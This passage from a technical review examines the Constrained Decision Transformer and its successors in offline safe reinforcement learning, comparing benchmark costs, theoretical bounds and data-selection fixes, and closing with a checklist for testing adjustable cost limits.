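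Another new method, presented in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), has the stricter aim of avoiding every violation. It uses the recordings to estimate whether the agent can still do this from its current state. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, discards those that it estimates will lead to a violation and takes the most rewarding one left. The method was within the limit on all 26 tasks tested, while CDT was within it on 10. However, DSRL's scoring uses only the average episode cost, so it doesn't test whether the method avoids every violation.

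In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) adapted the DSRL data to a problem in which the learner is given no rewards or costs. They labelled every trajectory as high-reward or not and as safe or not. For each task, they gave the learner ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe ones and the full dataset without labels. DexDICE has to imitate the high-reward examples while staying within the range of behaviour in the safe ones. It met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

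CDT needs rewards and costs, so Seo and colleagues gave it estimated labels of 0 or 1, and it stayed within the limit on 20 tasks. This is a fair comparison for people who have only example trajectories. However, it is weak evidence of how CDT would do with the full data, because the policy can't distinguish a minor violation from a serious one with labels this coarse.

Han, Kim and Lee (2026) build on CDT itself in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*. Their method, SAS, makes a trained CDT safer without changing its weights. Before an episode, the model generates several possible trajectories from the starting state. SAS looks for one that stays close to situations that are common in the data, and adds a short piece of it to the model's input as an example to follow. On the 12 Goal, Push and Button tasks, this lowered CDT's average cost from 1.18 to 0.895 while its average reward stayed at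 about 0.39. The number of tasks within the cost limit rose from three to nine, although three of those nine had a normalised cost of 0.98.

SAS treats common behaviour as safe. Han and colleagues justify this by saying that expert recordings concentrate in safe regions, but the DSRL data include risky trajectories by design, with costs of up to 300 on these tasks. This may be why SAS raised CDT's cost on three of the 12 tasks, including PointGoal1, where it rose from 1.12 to 1.27. Han and colleagues acknowledge that SAS depends on how well the data cover the task.

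*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) applies CDT to traffic lights. Its policy controls the signals on a simulated grid of 16 intersections so that an ambulance or fire engine can get through quickly. The reward mainly reflects the emergency vehicle's progress, and the cost is the delay to other traffic. A dispatcher could change the reward and cost targets without retraining the policy, for example to allow more disruption for a cardiac arrest.

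Su and colleagues tried nine combinations of the two targets. Other vehicles lost an average of 5.2 to 5.8 seconds each with the strictest cost target and 8.4 to 14.2 seconds with the loosest, depending on the reward target. The emergency vehicle took 82 to 94 seconds in every case.

The strict cost target didn't slow the emergency vehicle, which took 82 to 86 seconds under it and 85 to 94 under the loose one. On the same grid, an ordinary Decision Transformer could reduce the delay for other traffic to 5.4 only by slowing the emergency vehicle to 138 seconds. CDT seems to have avoided this trade-off, but the paper doesn't explain how. Su and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it still needs a formal analysis of constraint violations.

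### Why the scores are hard to compare

CDT's scores show how much the choice of limits and data matters. Three of these papers tested it on the same eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and the same nine driving tasks.

| Test | Cost limit | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10, 20 and 40, averaged | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
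| Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| Seo and colleagues | Set by the authors, with estimated labels | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

On the driving tasks, CDT looks fairly safe in one test, unsafe in another and extremely cautious in the third. Part of the difference arises because the same behaviour gets a higher normalised cost when the limit is lower. On the Ant velocity task, a policy that copied all the data had a normalised cost of 3.72 in the 2024 results and 12.19 in those of Keswani and colleagues, who used a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium. These correspond to actual costs of about 128 and 122, so the two policies were almost equally unsafe.

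Copying old scores into new papers can also introduce mistakes. Han and colleagues' table lists BC-All's cost on PointButton1 as 10.5 instead of the 1.05 in the 2024 table. This raises BC-All's average cost over the 12 tasks from 1.06 to 1.85 and makes it look much less safe than it was.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers could overfit their methods to the three simulators, and they hope to see tests with real data. The traffic study uses a different simulator, which treats traffic as a flow and leaves out lane changes and drivers' reactions to sirens. Only Seo and colleagues used a physical robot. They recorded 114 runs of a wheeled robot that a person steered around obstacles with a joystick, and DexDICE then reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. They didn't test CDT on the robot.

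## Changing the cost limit after training

A CDT user can choose the cost limit after training by entering it as the target cost. Liu and colleagues call this zero-shot adaptation, because the network's weights stay the same. To their knowledge, CDT is "the first successful offline safe RL approach" to do this without solving a constrained optimisation problem.

They tested the claim on the five Run and Circle tasks by fixing the target reward and varying the target cost. CDT's measured cost followed the target and stayed below it, then levelled off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the data. A simpler policy, which copied recorded actions given the current state and the episode's total cost, also adapted somewhat within the recorded range. Above that range, its cost jumped on Car-Run and its reward fell sharply on other tasks.

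Levelling off is the safe way to fail, since the policy only leaves some of its allowance unused. But Liu and colleagues describe extrapolation only towards looser limits. A limit stricter than anything in the recordings would be a harder test and more important for safety.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the target cost and raised the target reward. Without relabelling, the measured cost rose until it exceeded the limit. With relabelling, CDT stayed within the limit even at very high target rewards.

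Liu and colleagues note that CDT needs immediate reward and cost measurements and that zero violations are difficult to achieve. They add that CDT needs more computing power than simpler methods, has no theoretical guarantee of safety, and can still perform badly if the user chooses poor targets.

### An earlier method with the same ability

CDT was probably not the first method whose cost limit could be changed after training. In January 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented *SaFormer*, a transformer that also takes the cost limit as an input and accepts new limits without retraining. They called it the first sequence-modelling approach to offline safe reinforcement learning. The two groups probably worked independently, since the CDT paper appeared only a month later and doesn't cite SaFormer.

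SaFormer's user enters only a cost limit, and the network predicts suitable target rewards from it. At each step, the network generates several candidate actions, and a second network estimates the cost that would follow each one. SaFormer discards the actions whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance and, from the rest, takes the one with the highest target reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested SaFormer on three datasets recorded from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with the total force applied by its motors as the cost. They tried four limits per dataset, and SaFormer met 11 of the 12. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in two of the datasets the loosest limit was less than 2 per cent above the strictest. In the third, the limits ranged more widely, from 3,928 to 4,493, and SaFormer exceeded the strictest with a cost of 4,203. For limits below the recorded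 range, it needed further training with 200 new episodes in the simulator.

Whether CDT was the first *successful* method depends on what counts as success. CDT's tests covered a wider range of limits and more varied tasks, but SaFormer had already shown the basic ability to change the cost limit after training.

### A harder test

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested the adjustable limit on 15 DSRL tasks: the five velocity tasks, eight Goal and Button tasks, and two Circle tasks. The cost limit was 20 for the velocity tasks and 25 for the others. They trained CDT on the full data with three seeds, then ran it for 100 episodes at each of several target costs. The lowest target was a fifth of the limit or slightly above.

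CDT met the limit on five of the 15 tasks when the target cost equaled the limit, and on seven with the safest target for each task. It broke the limit at every target on all eight Goal and Button tasks. The table shows the measured costs for some tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target equal to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 20 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
| Swimmer velocity | 20 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 21.5 |
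| PointCircle2 | 25 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 32.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 30.3 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 101.2 |

On Swimmer and PointCircle2, lowering the target lowers the cost, but the actual cost is far from the target. A user who wants a cost below 25 on PointCircle2 can get it by entering 10. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the target has almost no effect, and on CarGoal1 the strictest target gave the highest cost.

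The count of seven is also generous, because it compares every result with the original limit of 20 or 25. If each target is treated as the limit, CDT met a target of 5 on only three of the 15 tasks and a target of 10 on four.

Results were better on five tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, the simulator used in the 2023 experiments. The cost limit for these tasks was 10. In the main comparison, a target of 10 led to costs between 11 and 15 on four of the tasks, but a target of 2 brought the cost below 10 on all five. CDT also earned much more reward than the methods that copy selected safe trajectories. However, finding the right target means running a policy that might be unsafe.

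The Button results may make CDT look worse than it is. A cost of 100 at all three of the benchmark's limits (20, 40 and 80) would give an average normalised cost of 2.9. The group's 2024 results for the Goal and Button tasks were at most 1.68. Haroon and Fleming trained CDT in their own codebase, which may explain some of the gap. Their costs on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 are closer to the earlier results. Keswani and colleagues also found that CDT often exceeded strict cost limits.

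### Why a target is not a limit

CDT is trained to predict the recorded action from the reward and cost that followed. This objective doesn't treat exceeding the target cost as worse than falling short of it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the central problem, because reward should be maximised and cost limited, but the network learns to match both. Relabelling teaches CDT to favour the cost target when the reward and cost targets conflict, but only by adding training examples.

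With unlimited data and a perfect network, and leaving relabelling aside, CDT would choose actions according to Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, F) = β(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s).

Here β(a | s) is how often the recordings contain action a in state s, and F is the requested pair of reward and cost. P(F | s, a) is the chance that an episode ends with exactly that pair after action a is taken in state s, and P(F | s) is the same chance averaged over all recorded actions in that state. The policy therefore favours actions that were common among the episodes with the requested result.

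This fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can take a detour, which always has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, or a shortcut, which has a reward of 20 but a cost of 40 nine times out of ten. The recordings contain 50 of each, so about five of the shortcuts incurred no cost. If the user requests a reward of 20 at a cost of 0, only those episodes match. The policy takes the shortcut every time, and its average cost is 36. Lowering the target cost can't help, because it is already 0.

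Even a policy given only the cost target would be too optimistic. Of the 55 episodes with zero cost, five used the shortcut, so the policy would take it one time in eleven and incur an average cost of about 3.3. Brandfonbrener et al. and Paster et al. both described this problem in 2022 for models given a target reward. CDT's relabelling can make it worse by copying episodes in which the shortcut happened to incur no cost.

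An effect like this could explain the flat results on the Goal and Button tasks, where the layout of hazards is random. Haroon and Fleming offer the related explanation that CDT tries to follow a trade-off between reward and cost that the data don't contain. The data do contain safe behaviour, since BC-Safe met the limit on seven of these eight tasks. But BC-Safe earned much less reward than CDT, which suggests that the data lack safe behaviour with high reward. Haroon and Fleming's sweep gives one result for each target cost, so it doesn't show whether a lower target reward would have made CDT safe.

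### What the theory guarantees

Bai and colleagues prove a bound on how far CDT can miss its targets. For cost, it is

target cost − actual average cost ≤ Cε(1/α + 2)H².

- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- α measures coverage. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the episodes that the recorded behaviour produces must have exactly the requested reward and cost.
- ε measures randomness. At each step, the chance that the reward, cost or next state differs from its usual value is at most ε. (This is unrelated to the ε that measures a dataset's difficulty.)
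- C is a fixed constant. The paper gives no value, but the steps of the proof suggest that it is close to 1.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a perfect network and targets that fall by the reward and cost received at each step.

If nothing is random, ε is 0 and CDT hits its targets exactly. A little randomness is enough to make the bound useless. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.01 and H = 200, the bound is 0.001 × 102 × 40,000 = 4,080 times C. If C is 1, that is 4,080, but a 200-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step can't cost more than 200. Reducing the bound to 10 would require ε to be about 0.0000025, or one random deviation in 400,000 steps. The real error may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem can't establish that a policy is safe.

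The printed inequality also limits the wrong error. It limits the target cost minus the actual cost, which is positive only when the policy incurs less cost than the user allowed, and that is harmless. A policy with a target of 10 and an actual cost of 150 gives −140, which easily satisfies the inequality. The proof seems to cover costs above the target too, because its main steps limit the size of the gap in either direction, but Bai and colleagues write it out only for reward and say that the cost case is analogous.

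The theorem is more useful for explaining when CDT should work. Random layouts affect α because coverage has to hold for every starting state. A user who enters the same targets in every episode asks for the same result in open and crowded layouts, but the recordings may contain no such result for the crowded ones.

Experiments with less data partly support this account. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of HalfCheetah velocity trajectories with the highest rewards, CDT's normalised cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64. On the Walker2d velocity task, the cost rose to 0.86 when they removed 30 per cent but fell to 0 when they removed 40 per cent.

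### Attempts to fix it

Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, keeps CDT's inputs but changes the training objective in three ways. It gives more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost, favours actions with a high estimated future reward, and adds a Lagrangian-style penalty on estimated future cost. The penalty uses a fixed reference level of 10 instead of the user's limit. CDT was designed to avoid such cost estimates, but RCDT uses them only during training, and the user can still change the target cost afterwards.

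RCDT had an average normalised cost below 1 on 29 of 34 DSRL tasks, compared with 23 for CDT. Its average reward on the driving tasks was 0.69, against CDT's 0.40. The comparison excludes the four Button tasks, where Haroon and Fleming found CDT's highest costs. On nine of the 29 tasks, RCDT's normalised cost averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 over three limits, so the policy may well have exceeded the strictest limit on some of them. Bai and colleagues don't report the cost at each limit, which would show whether RCDT's limit is more adjustable than CDT's.

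As a safeguard, SaFormer's second network checks actions before the policy takes them. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the policy broke the cost limit in 55.6 per cent of their tests. This was early evidence that a cost target alone might not be enough to keep a policy within its limit.

OASIS, from Zhao's group, uses a generative model to shift the training data towards low cost and high reward. Haroon and Fleming instead select safer trajectories from the existing data. They train a network on pairs of short clips, each labelled to show which clip is safer, and use it to score whole trajectories. They then check 200 randomly chosen trajectories against the cost limit to decide how many of the top-scoring trajectories to keep. The procedure either certifies that at most 25 per cent of the selection is unsafe or issues no certificate. The chance that it issues a false certificate is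 at most 10 per cent.

It certified selections for four of the 15 tasks. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on three selections per task with three seeds each, and all 36 policies met the limit. Half of these runs were on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where CDT was already safe with the full data, so only the other two tasks test whether the selections make it safe. The table gives the unnormalised rewards and costs for those two tasks, where the cost limit is 25.

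| Policy | CarGoal1 reward | CarGoal1 cost | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, full data | 26.1 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 36.8 |
| CDT, full data, no relabelling | 28.1 | 52.1 | 22.7 | 47.0 |
| CDT, selected data | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Copying the selected data | 8.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| BC-Safe | 10.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

Selection made CDT safe but reduced its reward by about three quarters. Simply copying the selected trajectories earned more, and BC-Safe earned more still. The selection also depends on one cost limit, so a user who wanted a very different limit would probably have to select new data and retrain, which an adjustable policy is meant to avoid.

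CDT also needs a selection with very few unsafe trajectories. When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40 per cent of the selected trajectories to be unsafe, CDT met the limit on 14 of 24 selections, while plain copying met it on 22. Copying averages over the whole selection, so the safe majority dominates, whereas a high target reward steers CDT towards the most rewarding trajectories, which are often unsafe.

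Wang and Zhou criticised CDT for failing to combine parts of different trajectories, and they use learned value estimates to address that weakness. Other researchers replace the single cost target with more detailed safety specifications. Better targets could describe the desired behaviour more precisely, but the network still needs recordings that show how to achieve it.

### How to check the limit before relying on it

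Anyone who plans to change a CDT's cost limit after training should measure the actual effect of the target cost in a simulator or in closely supervised trials.

1. Plot the recorded trajectories by cost and reward, and mark the targets you intend to use. If few recordings lie near a target, or the ones that do seem lucky, expect the policy to miss it.
2. Train with several random seeds. Run each policy for about 100 episodes at each target cost, starting well below the strictest limit you need.
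3. Plot measured cost against target cost. If the line rises but sits too high, as on PointCircle2, enter a lower target. If it is flat and above the limit, as on PointButton1, the target cost can't make the policy safe.
4. Repeat the sweep with lower target rewards, in case the policy is breaking the limit to reach a reward that the data can't support safely.
5. Check each limit separately, and look at the worst episodes as well as the average.
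6. Train BC-Safe at each limit and compare. CDT is worth using where it stays within the limit and earns more reward.
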